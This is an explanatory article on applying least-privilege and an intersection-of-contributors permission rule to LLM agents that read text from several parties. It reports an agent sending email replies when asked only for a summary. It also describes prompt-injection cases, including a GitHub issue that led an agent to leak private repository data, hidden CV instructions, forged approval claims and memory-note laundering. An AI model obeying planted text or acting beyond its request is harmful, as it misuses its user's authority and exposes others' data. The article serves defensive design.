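# Least-privilege permissions for LLM agents that process content from multiple parties

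## Background: whose authority an agent uses when it acts

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, so that its output causes actions outside the conversation, such as sending an email, changing a customer's record or editing a company's code. It needs permissions for these actions, and commonly borrows them from the person it works for. It also reads text by other people, such as web pages, customers' emails and colleagues' notes, and any of that text can change what it does next. The agent may therefore use one person's permissions because of what someone else wrote. Programmers met a version of this problem in the 1970s. One answer for agents is to let them do only what every contributor to the text may do.

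### Tool calls and context

A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, ordinary software checks the model's output for tool calls, which are requests to run an operation with arguments such as a recipient or a record number. The software runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, which may be another tool call. Many products attach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a small program called an MCP server offers a service's operations to any agent that connects to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, uses the term "action boundary" for all the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected things: files, commands, the network, and whatever the agent stores for later.

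The context is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. For an agent, this consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of every tool call so far. Once a support agent has opened a ticket, the context contains both the employee's request and the customer's text. Labels mark where each piece of text came from, and developers train models to rank the pieces by source, with the user's request above anything a tool returns. But the labels are part of the same text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything is "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes.

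### Why a model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data

Prompt injection is text in a model's context that makes the model do what the text's author wants instead of what the user wants. Willison, a software developer, coined the term and distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user persuades a model to do something its maker forbids. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Agents are mainly exposed to indirect prompt injection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that in this kind of attack, the attacker never interacts with the model directly. The attacker leaves text in a page, an email or a document, and the agent fetches it while doing a legitimate task.

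Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases, and the comparison has misled people. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains where the comparison fails. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a query, so a visitor who types SQL can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. This works because a database treats instructions and data differently.

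A language model processes instructions and data in the same way, by predicting the next token from all the text so far. David C finds no underlying distinction between the two. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. Developers can train a model to prioritize the recruiter's request, mark the CV as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. These methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws the same contrast with computer memory, where an operating system can mark a region as data and the processor will not execute it. There is no widely adopted equivalent for a model's context.

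The style of a passage can override its source label in a model's internal processing. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different source labels and trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which source the model registered. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation with falsified labels. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning, with 85% probability, even though they were labeled as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when confusion about the source was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

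Training has made prompt injection harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the model GPT-6 Astra in September, describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same week, ranks it as the company's most robust model to that date on an external benchmark. But both compare the new models only with older ones, and success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant against a fixed set of attacks, and fewer than 1% worked. They then ran an automated attacker that manipulated the circumstances of a request, such as who was asking and who had approved it, and 96.7% of its attacks worked. The paper came out in May, before the September models, so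 that figure can't be used to estimate today's rate, but the gap between fixed and persistent attacks is more likely to hold for newer models than the figure itself.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also doubt that cleanly separating instructions from data would be enough. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Even if the agent recognises that sentence as data, it cannot tell whether the approval is real. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, with one version in each pair claiming an authority that the user had not necessarily granted. Two detectors made by Meta told the versions apart about as well as chance. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks in the wild increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives the target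 with a plausible story.

### Permissions and least privilege

If the model cannot be relied on to ignore an outsider, the damage an outsider can do depends on what the agent is permitted to do. Computer security has a settled vocabulary for describing permissions. Much of it comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which describes how a shared computer should protect its users from one another. A principal is a person, organisation or program that holds its own permissions. A permission allows one particular form of access, so permission to read a file is distinct from permission to change it. An access control list is attached to an object, such as a file, and names the principals that may use it. When a request comes in, the system checks whether the requester is on the list.

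The most quoted principle in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper uses an airline to show why users should differ in authority. A reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while gate staff can also print the passenger list for their flights. The airline may withhold the list from the clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. This restriction makes sense even if the clerk is honest, because least privilege limits the harm from accidents and errors as well as from malice. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a permission.

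Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares them with apps on an Android phone. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can pick the permissions it needs from a menu and present them to the user at installation. An agent's task is described in ordinary language, often incompletely, and changes as the agent learns more. Giving the agent all of its user's permissions is easy but risky, even without an attacker. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, the user asked only for a summary of some emails, but Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, also sent a reply in about half the cases. A version with extra training against prompt injection did so in more than 85%. Withholding permission to send email would have prevented these replies.

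Even an agent that has only the permissions its job requires may hold powerful ones while it reads text written by someone who has no right to use them.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of that situation. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because some inessential details were changed.

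Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler collected statistics on its own use in another file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in the directory. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave the compiler that name. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the billing records.

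The compiler wrote where its customer had told it to, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. The problem was that the compiler ran, in Hardy's words, "with authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own licence to write the statistics, but no way to specify which one to use. Security engineers have since used the term "confused deputy" for a program that holds power on one party's behalf and is induced by another party to misuse it.

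Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need revising whenever a new one was added. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but some people had legitimate reasons to send output there. Tymshare did let a program "switch hats" to declare whose authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two hats. Access control lists do not solve the problem either, though Hardy leaves the proof to the reader. A list can record that the compiler may write to the billing file, but not whom the compiler is writing for at the moment. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would have to supply a capability for his output file, and he had none for the billing file.

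That remedy works in a compiler because separate parts of the program write the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer can give each part its own ticket. In a language model, a single computation over the whole context produces every tool call, so a programmer has nowhere in the code to record that one call serves the user and the next serves the author of an email. This is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only make attacks on a language model less likely or less harmful. He advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit the agent's actions with safeguards outside the model. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using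 AI Agents* (2026) describes the attack in terms similar to Hardy's. The attacker effectively initiates the action using the user's authority, and the severity grows with the authority available at that moment.

### The GitHub case of 2025

GitHub is a service where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. Anyone with an account can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), the security company Invariant Labs demonstrates an attack on repositories set up for the purpose. Their owner has connected an agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to his account through GitHub's MCP server. An outsider files an issue on his public repository, with text in it intended for an agent. The owner later makes an ordinary request, asking his agent to look through the open issues. The agent reads the outsider's issue, fetches material from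 the owner's private repositories, and publishes it on the public repository in a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Anyone can then read the names of the owner's private projects, his salary and his plan to move to South America.

The outsider had no access to the private repositories, but the agent did because, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, it used the owner's account. The owner was entitled to make each tool call, so a check of his permissions would have passed them all, just as the operating system at Tymshare passed the compiler's request. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem on its side alone. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but many users had already chosen "Always Allow" and stopped checking the calls. Invariant Labs sells security tools for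 agents and advertises them in its post, but GitHub has acknowledged the same route of attack. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories and, by default, block any that contained an exposed secret such as a password or access key. A salary is not such a secret, and GitHub cautioned that the scan would not stop leaks of other data. It advised users to keep giving their agents least-privilege credentials.

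The weakness has persisted since that case. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, all through the same flaw. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing their own tools for such attacks.

### A support desk with three people

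Most agents at work deal with ordinary customers and colleagues rather than anonymous attackers. Suppose Dana, the support lead at a software firm, asks an agent to handle a ticket from a customer, Farah. The agent works with Dana's permissions. It reads an email from Farah and notes on the problem by Eli, an engineer at the firm, so its context now holds text by three people. It might take four actions, and each person's own permissions for them are as follows.

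| Action | Dana (support lead) | Eli (engineer) | Farah (customer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| View Farah's ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update the customer record | Yes | Yes | No |
| Issue a refund | Yes | No | No |
| Send an outside email | Yes | No | Yes |

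## The rule: only what every contributor may do

The intersection rule limits Dana's agent to the actions that every contributor may take. A contributor is a principal who wrote, or could have altered, content that reached the model before the action. Once the agent has read the email and the notes, Dana, Eli and Farah are all contributors. Only Dana may issue refunds, so the agent may not issue one, even if Dana asked for it and neither Eli nor Farah mentioned refunds.

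### Early statements of the rule

Programmers stated the rule informally before anyone proved anything about it. In an online discussion of prompt injection in August 2025, one programmer proposed that developers assume that anyone with even partial control of a field a language model reads controls the agent, unless they can prove otherwise. The agent must then keep only the privileges that this person also has. An agent that reads a ticket from an anonymous visitor could do only what the company would let an anonymous visitor do, and an agent that reads emails from two people could do only what both of them may do.

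Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, proposed a shorter version in an exchange on X: once a model has read somebody's text, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". David C, who quotes the exchange in his post for the NCSC, likes its simplicity and concludes that a model processing emails from random outsiders should have no access to privileged tools.

Read literally, the shorter version gives the wrong result when the party has a right that the user lacks. Suppose Eli, not Dana, runs the agent and asks it to summarise Farah's email. Eli may view the ticket and update the customer record. Farah may view the ticket and send outside emails. If the agent's privileges become Farah's, Eli's agent can now send outside emails, which the firm does not let Eli do. The result is worse if Eli has the agent open a note by Dana, because its privileges would rise to Dana's and Eli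 could obtain a refund that he has no authority to issue. The word "drops" suggests that Willison and Bista were thinking instead of a stranger's text reaching a user's agent. A stranger usually has fewer rights than the user, so both versions give the same result. An intersection also gives the right result in Eli's two cases, because it keeps only the rights he shares with the other person.

### The formula and the support desk

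A little notation makes the rule exact. This version follows Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, a paper from the University of Oxford. Let P(u, a) mean that principal u may take action a, and let X be the set of contributors. Then:

Permitted(X) = the set of actions a for which P(u, a) holds for every u in X

To compute it, write out each contributor's permissions and keep the actions that appear on every list. The support desk gives these results:

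| Contributors | Actions the agent may take | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | View the ticket, update the record, issue a refund, send an outside email | 4 |
| Dana and Eli | View the ticket, update the record | 2 |
| Dana and Farah | View the ticket, send an outside email | 2 |
| Dana, Eli and Farah | View the ticket | 1 |

After reading Eli's notes, the agent can no longer send outside email or issue refunds. Farah's email also rules out refunds, along with updates to the record. After reading both, the agent can look at the ticket but can't act on it, which is a serious drawback of the rule. The order of reading doesn't affect the final set of permitted actions, and a second email from Farah changes nothing because she is already in X.

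Adding a contributor never adds a permission. If group Y contains everyone in group X and perhaps others, then everyone in Y, including everyone in X, may take every action in Permitted(Y). Those actions are therefore also in Permitted(X).

This property makes the rule useful against prompt injection. Even if Farah's email tells a convincing story about a refund that Dana's manager has approved, it can reduce the agent's permissions but cannot expand them. However, Farah can reduce them deliberately. Anyone who can get a message in front of the agent can take away actions that its user wanted, so an outsider who cannot misuse the agent may still be able to stop it from working.

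The formula is dangerous when X is empty. Suppose a scheduled job starts the agent and the software records no author for the agent's instructions. The condition "every contributor may take this action" is then true of every action, because there is no contributor who lacks permission. The formula would let the agent issue refunds, delete records and do anything else its tools support, which is more than any employee may do. A system that applies the rule must therefore refuse to act when X is empty. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's system similarly marks the whole set as unknown and refuses the action if any input has no recorded author.

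### What Conflux proves

In computer security, privilege escalation usually means gaining rights that nobody granted. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (November 2026) adapt the term to agents. An action escalates privilege if at least one principal who influenced it lacks permission for it when the agent carries it out. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ava's request determines the tool and the record, and Ben's report supplies only the status. Ben still influenced the action, so the agent may make the update only if Ben had permission to make it himself. Otherwise, the update is an escalation, even though there was no attack.

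This definition depends on who wrote a text, not on whether the text is malicious or contains instructions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue that a guarantee is impossible without knowing the author. Suppose the model receives exactly the same text and user request in two runs, but the text's author is permitted to take the resulting action in only one of them. A deterministic defence, which always gives the same answer to the same input, must decide both runs alike if it examines only the text and the request. It therefore either allows an escalation in one run or blocks legitimate work in the other.

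Their system works out the contributors from two records. One lists the authors of everything the model has read during the run. The other lists the authors of the arguments that decide what the action affects, such as a record number. The system combines the two lists and applies the intersection rule, taking each person's permissions from the organisation's access-control system, its existing record of who may do what to which resource. The theorem states that an action does not escalate privilege if five assumptions hold:

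1. Every action with an outside effect goes through the check, and none runs without approval.
2. The record of contributors is accurate. It names everyone whose input influenced the model's proposal or the action, including the choice of tool or recipient, and copying a text never removes its authors.
3. The software that makes the decision really does apply the intersection rule.
4. The action that runs is the one the software checked, and the software checks the permissions again immediately beforehand, leaving no gap in which they could change.
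5. The set of contributors is known and not empty.

The proof shows that two statements remain true after every event in a run. The record contains everyone who has influenced the run so far, and everyone who influenced a completed action had permission for it. When the agent reads a document, the software adds the document's authors to the record and removes nobody, so both statements remain true. When the model produces a proposal, nobody gains any authority. When the agent is about to act, the action must go through the check (assumption 1), and the check always has names to test (assumption 5). The action passes only if everyone on the record may take it (assumption 3). Everyone who influenced the action is on the record (assumption 2), and the approved action is the one that happens (assumption 4), so everyone who influenced the action had permission for it.

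If the assumptions hold, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of the rule, so the theorem is useful mainly as a list of what engineers have to get right. It does not establish that any particular program meets the assumptions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider accurate provenance (the record of which principals a piece of content came from) the most contestable assumption. They also leave messages outside the theorem and treat them as disclosures that need separate checks on who may see what. An organisation that wants the theorem to cover outgoing email would need to record whether each person may send it, as the support desk's table does.

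Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that the rule is maximal, meaning that no safe rule using the same information permits more. Suppose another rule uses only the recorded contributors and the access-control system. If it allows an action outside Permitted(X), some contributor lacks permission for that action, so the rule has allowed an escalation. If it forbids an action inside Permitted(X), it is stricter but no safer by this definition. A developer who finds the intersection rule too strict must therefore either get better information, such as a more exact record showing that Farah's email never reached the model before the refund, or accept some escalations.

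### Older versions of the rule

The idea of reducing a program's power according to what it has read is about fifty years old. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt trace their rule to a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba at the MITRE Corporation. Biba gave each program and file an integrity level, a ranking of how far it could be trusted. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a file of lower integrity falls to that file's level and can no longer change anything above that level. In 2000 Timothy Fraser described LOMAC, which brought the policy to Linux. A program that read data from the network fell to a low level and could no longer alter important system files. LOMAC had the same conflict between security and usefulness that agents have now, because programs sometimes needed to read untrusted data and then do trusted work.

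The levels that Biba and Fraser lowered are ranked from low to high, but permissions can't always be ranked. Eli may update the customer record but not send outside emails, and Farah may do the reverse, so neither ranks above the other. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore keep the identity of every contributor and intersect their permissions. The intersection is the largest set of permissions that every contributor has, just as the minimum is the highest level that exceeds nobody's own.

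Java's designers were already intersecting permissions in the late 1990s. A Java program could combine trusted code on the user's machine with code downloaded from a website. When any of this code attempted a sensitive operation, such as deleting a file, Java examined the call stack, the chain of procedures waiting for one another to finish. This check, called stack inspection, required every procedure on the stack to have permission for the operation, although trusted code could take responsibility by marking a point where the check stopped.

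Stack inspection misses code that has already finished. Suppose a trusted program asks a downloaded plug-in for the name of a temporary file to delete. The plug-in returns the name of the password file and leaves the stack. When the trusted program tries to delete that file, the inspection finds only trusted code and allows it. In *Access Control Based on Execution History* (2003), Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet proposed that a program's current rights should by default be the intersection of the rights of all code that had run, including code no longer on the stack. Trusted code could restore rights only by an explicit step.

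An agent is in much the same position as the program that trusted the plug-in. In the GitHub case, the tool call that fetched the outsider's issue had ended before the agent opened the pull request, so a check on the operations still in progress would have found only the repository owner's request. But the issue's text was still in the context, where it let the outsider influence the model's actions. Like Abadi and Fournet's approach, the intersection rule considers the whole history, but it counts contributors of text instead of pieces of code.

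### Whether a contributor is really in control

The rule treats everyone who contributed text as someone who might be giving the agent orders. Most emails contain no attack, and current models ignore most of the attacks they encounter, so this assumption is usually false. In the August 2025 discussion, one of the main developers of GitHub's MCP server, speaking for himself, accepted the argument but replied that it depended on the phrase "unless you can prove otherwise". He gave the example of a programmer working on private code who wants an agent to find a bug report about a public library. The report could contain an injection, but the agent cannot easily do the job without it. He was comfortable with that risk in an editor where he could inspect each action before it ran. GitHub's more autonomous coding agent used the same server only for reading, with access to a single repository.

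His product was then the standard example of the problem, so he had reason to defend such uses. But he is right that the rule depends on what counts as proof. The obvious candidate for proof is a model's resistance to injection in tests, and recent results are impressive. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks on the model as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

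In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The approvals Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian invented were claims of this kind. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, summarised in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), show few failures when an attacker types directly into the chat and more when the attack arrives through tools and outside content. The intersection rule addresses the second route.

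Progress has also been uneven, and whether a new model counts as an improvement can depend on the test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and noted comparable regressions in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8, with attackers succeeding 2.6% of the time.

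An attack's success rate can depend more on the setting and the number of attempts than on which model is used. VentureBeat reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, by now an old model. In a restricted coding environment, one attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, an attacker got through 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do better, but developers still cannot assume that a rate measured in one setting applies to another.

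A low success rate is a poor substitute for proof when an attacker can keep trying. If each message has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison makes the same objection: "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." Low rates can justify taking a risk where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as in the library example with a person watching, but they cannot show that a particular contributor had no control over a particular action. That evidence has to come from how the system is built, for instance if ordinary software passes only a valid customer number from an email to the agent.

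### What the rule lets through

A contributor can still misuse rights that he already has. Suppose Eli is angry with a customer and writes a note that leads Dana's agent to enter false information in the customer's record. Dana and Eli are both allowed to update records, so the rule allows the change. Eli could have made it himself, and no privilege has escalated under the definition in *Conflux*. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state that an attacker's action need not violate the rule. Eli may still gain from using the agent, because the firm's logs may attribute the change to it rather than to him.

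Farah and Dana may both email anyone, so the agent can still send an email after reading Farah's message. But that email would carry the firm's name and could contain other customers' data, while an email from Farah's own account contains only what she knows. The rule allows both because the table treats them as the same action, "send an outside email". Permission for an action does not guarantee a safe recipient, amount or destination, so the organisation needs further checks for those.

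Two contributors can also collude. If they have different permissions, writing to the same agent gains them nothing, because the agent keeps only the permissions they share. Eli and Farah together leave it with fewer permissions than either has alone. Collusion is a problem when both already have the permission. Suppose the firm expects its two support leads to review each other's refunds independently, but they have agreed to approve refunds for each other's friends. Every refund passes, since both leads may issue refunds. The intersection rule checks each person's permission separately and does not check whether they are acting independently. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave collusion between authorised principals to a separate policy.

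The rule also does little to prevent the model's own mistakes. When Dana is the only contributor, all four actions remain available, and the agent could still refund the wrong customer because it misread her request.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two better-known rules address the same danger without checking anyone's permissions. Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outgoing channel for communicating externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that make the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker through that channel. Willison advises avoiding the combination. Removing any one feature blocks the theft, and he considers the outgoing channel generally the easiest to remove. Vendors whose products were successfully attacked this way mostly closed that channel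 too. The channel can take many forms. For example, an agent that loads an image from a web address, or gives the user a link to click, can include stolen data in the address.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named Chromium policy. Within a session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or paying a deposit, so the rule covers more than data theft. An agent that needs all three abilities must have supervision, such as human approval of its actions, or start a new session with a fresh context. Meta also allows some changes within a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet and then open internal systems, provided it loses the ability to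 communicate externally at that point.

The rules give different results at the support desk. Dana's agent has the full trifecta because it can see customer records, reads an email from Farah, an outsider, and can send emails. If the firm follows Willison's usual advice and removes outgoing email, the data cannot leave that way, but the agent can still issue a refund while Farah's text is in its context. The intersection rule removes the refund, because Farah may not issue one, but leaves outgoing email, because she may send emails, so the agent could still leak customer records. Under the Rule of Two, the agent has all three properties and may not work unsupervised at all, which covers both dangers but restricts the agent more.

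In Eli's case, the Rule of Two is looser than the intersection rule. The firm would probably regard an engineer's notes as trustworthy, so the agent could read them and still issue refunds on its own. Under the intersection rule, the agent can't issue refunds after reading Eli's notes, because he has no authority over refunds, however honest he is. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that can read the user's inbox and send mail after processing messages from close friends, which are treated as trustworthy. But a friend may be reliable and still have no right to read the inbox. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it, and warns that the rule can still fail if a user confirms an action without reading it.

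The simpler rules need much less information than the intersection rule. A person choosing which tools to connect can check for the trifecta before the agent first runs, without knowing who will write to it. To apply the intersection rule, the software needs the name of every contributor and a current list of what each may do.

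## Find out who contributed

The software around the model has to build the contributor set. It cannot rely on the model to identify who wrote a passage, because an attacker can put a false attribution in the passage. The software can record contributors as it starts the run, fetches each document and carries out each tool call.

### Build the set as the agent works

The procedure below follows Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, who write A(d) for the recorded authors of an item d.

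1. When the run starts, add the user and whoever wrote the agent's standing instructions.
2. When the agent reads an item d, add everyone in A(d). If d has no recorded author, mark the whole set as unknown.
3. When the agent writes anything, including a summary, a file or a memory entry, record the entire current set as its authors.
4. Before an action, add the authors of any arguments that decide what the action affects, and pass the set to the permission check.

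A firm can record the standing instructions under a principal that represents the firm and is allowed to take every action the agent supports. The instructions then don't remove any permissions.

Step 3 is the easiest to forget. Suppose Dana's agent reads Farah's email and Eli's notes and saves a summary to the ticket. The agent wrote the summary, but its authors are Dana, Eli and Farah, because any of them could have affected what it says. A week later, another support lead asks his own agent to read only the summary and settle the case. The set should contain him, Dana, Eli and Farah, so his agent isn't allowed to issue a refund. If the ticket system had listed only Dana as the author, the set would contain just the two support leads and the refund would go through, possibly because of something Farah wrote.

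The set of contributors includes only writers. Eli does not become a contributor to a document by opening it, but if he types a figure from it into a note for the agent, he becomes an author of that figure along with whoever wrote the document.

### Cases where the author is unclear

**A document with many editors.** Everyone who edited the version the agent read is a contributor, including anyone who only deleted text. If Eli deletes "not" from Dana's refund policy, he reverses its meaning, but the page still looks like Dana's work. Many systems show only the owner or the last editor. Once Dana corrects a typo, a last-editor field replaces Eli's name with hers, and the agent can issue refunds under a policy he changed. Without a reliable edit history, the software has to count everyone who had permission to edit as a contributor.

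**Outsiders can fill in part of some fields.** The firm's ticket system might write "New ticket from" and then insert the company name that Farah typed when she signed up. She could have typed an instruction there, so she is a contributor to the whole line. If the software credits the line to the ticket system, her text carries the firm's authority. Someone who only chooses from a fixed list is also a contributor, as Ben was to Ava's update when his report supplied only a status.

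**A web page.** The contributors to a shop's page may include the shop, customers who write reviews, other sellers who list products, and advertisers, but the web address identifies only the shop. If the software records only the shop as a contributor, a stranger who writes a review gets whatever permissions the firm gives the shop. Most of these contributors have no account in the firm's access-control system, so a single principal can represent outsiders in general. In a worked example by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, an outside document adds a principal called "external" to the set, and the agent may not create a calendar event because "external" lacks permission to create one.

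Suppose Farah writes to Eli, who forwards her message to Dana, and Dana's agent reads it. The mail system can confirm that Eli sent the forwarded email. Farah wrote the original message and Eli could have altered it, so both are contributors. The line naming Farah as the original sender doesn't prove she wrote the message, because Eli could have typed that line. The software can look for her original message in the firm's mail store. If it finds none, it should treat the quoted part as having an unknown author. If the software records only Eli as a contributor, the agent may update the customer record, which Farah has no permission to do.

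An agent's software usually puts a description of each connected tool into the context before the agent reads any document, so anyone who publishes a tool or can later change its description contributes to every run. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, and found that they also load text from memory files, directory names and recent commit messages. It found 282 vulnerable sources in these products, where outside text could move into a place that the product trusted more or kept for longer. A developer who records authors only for documents and emails will miss the people who write tool descriptions and these other texts.

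The software must refuse to act after reading an item with no known author. This is stricter than the treatment of a stranger's web page, because the firm knows that a stranger wrote the page and has decided what strangers may do. Someone with more permissions than the user, or with none, could have written an unlabelled file. If the software left the file out when calculating permissions, it would ignore the file's author and could allow actions that the author has no permission to take. A firm that starts recording authorship today will have years of unlabelled files, and it would be convenient but wrong to credit them all to their current owners.

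**Someone who controls which messages reach an agent can change what it does without writing anything.** Suppose Dana's manager emails "Refund Farah's last order" and writes an hour later that the refund has already gone out. A contractor who runs the mail gateway holds back the second email. Everyone whose text reached the agent is allowed to issue refunds, so the agent refunds Farah a second time. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a hostile gateway as a case where their confinement theorem does not apply, because the record lists who wrote the delivered messages but omits the gateway. They propose a separate entry in the record for anyone who controls what reaches the model. Applied strictly, this would add spam filters and search engines to almost every set of contributors, so a firm has to decide which of these services it trusts as parts of its own system.

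### How copying removes an author

Laundering is the loss of an author from the record when somebody copies or rewrites a text. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's example, a trusted user named Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document. The system records Ava as the author because she created the file. An agent that reads the file is then allowed to do anything Ava is allowed to do, even though the attacker's words are influencing the agent. Ava may do this innocently, since people routinely paste text into new files.

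The record prevents laundering if the authors of every source are also authors of whatever somebody makes from it. Let Src(d) be the set of items that d directly draws on. The condition is:

A(s) ⊆ A(d) for every s in Src(d)

If every copy meets the condition, an author's name stays attached however many times the content is copied, so a summary of a summary is still labeled with Farah's name. The confinement theorem assumes this, among other things. The intersection rule checks only the names it receives, so it cannot detect a missing one.

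Software can meet the condition when the agent does the copying, because it handles both what the agent reads and what it writes. Copying by people is harder to track. A text editor could record the source of pasted text, but if Ava retypes a paragraph from her screen, no program records where it came from. The firm can then either treat her files as possibly containing anyone's text or accept a gap in the record.

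An agent's long-term memory can make outside text look trustworthy without any help from a person. Many agents condense what they have seen into short notes and load the notes in later sessions. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page containing an instruction to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitors. The agent saves this as the user's own workflow, and in a later task it looks like something the user wanted. The researchers had six small, older open models write such notes with no instruction to track sources. In one group of tests, 95.8% to 100% of the notes presented outside text as the user's history, a standard procedure or something similarly authoritative. This happened even where few of the attacks went on to succeed. Filtering the notes for suspicious wording is unreliable, because the rewriting often removes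 that wording and keeps the request.

Xu and colleagues kept the source of each note in a separate record that the model could not edit, and gave each claim no more authority than its least trusted source. No unauthorised high-risk action passed their check, provided the record was accurate. *MemLineage* (2026) tests the same route over two sessions. In the first, the agent summarises an outside vendor's document and saves the summary under the user's name. In the second, it retrieves only the summary. The MemLineage system keeps a link from the summary to the vendor's document, so it can still refuse a sensitive action that depends on the summary.

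A trusted tool can also make untrusted text look trustworthy. If the firm's search tool returns a stranger's page, the software can confirm that the result came from the tool, but the stranger is still the author. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a small synthetic demonstration in which a defence that ranked sources by trust failed every time false information arrived through a trusted tool. The defence never failed when the information kept the rank of its original source.

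Merging memories raises a different problem, because the merged note must keep the sources of all its parts. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured how planted information affected six current models in a simulated office assistant. Each model worked through 60 sessions and encountered 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. With no defence, the planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. Filtering new notes by keyword made no difference, and neither did deleting old tool output, because the model's own notes kept the false information.

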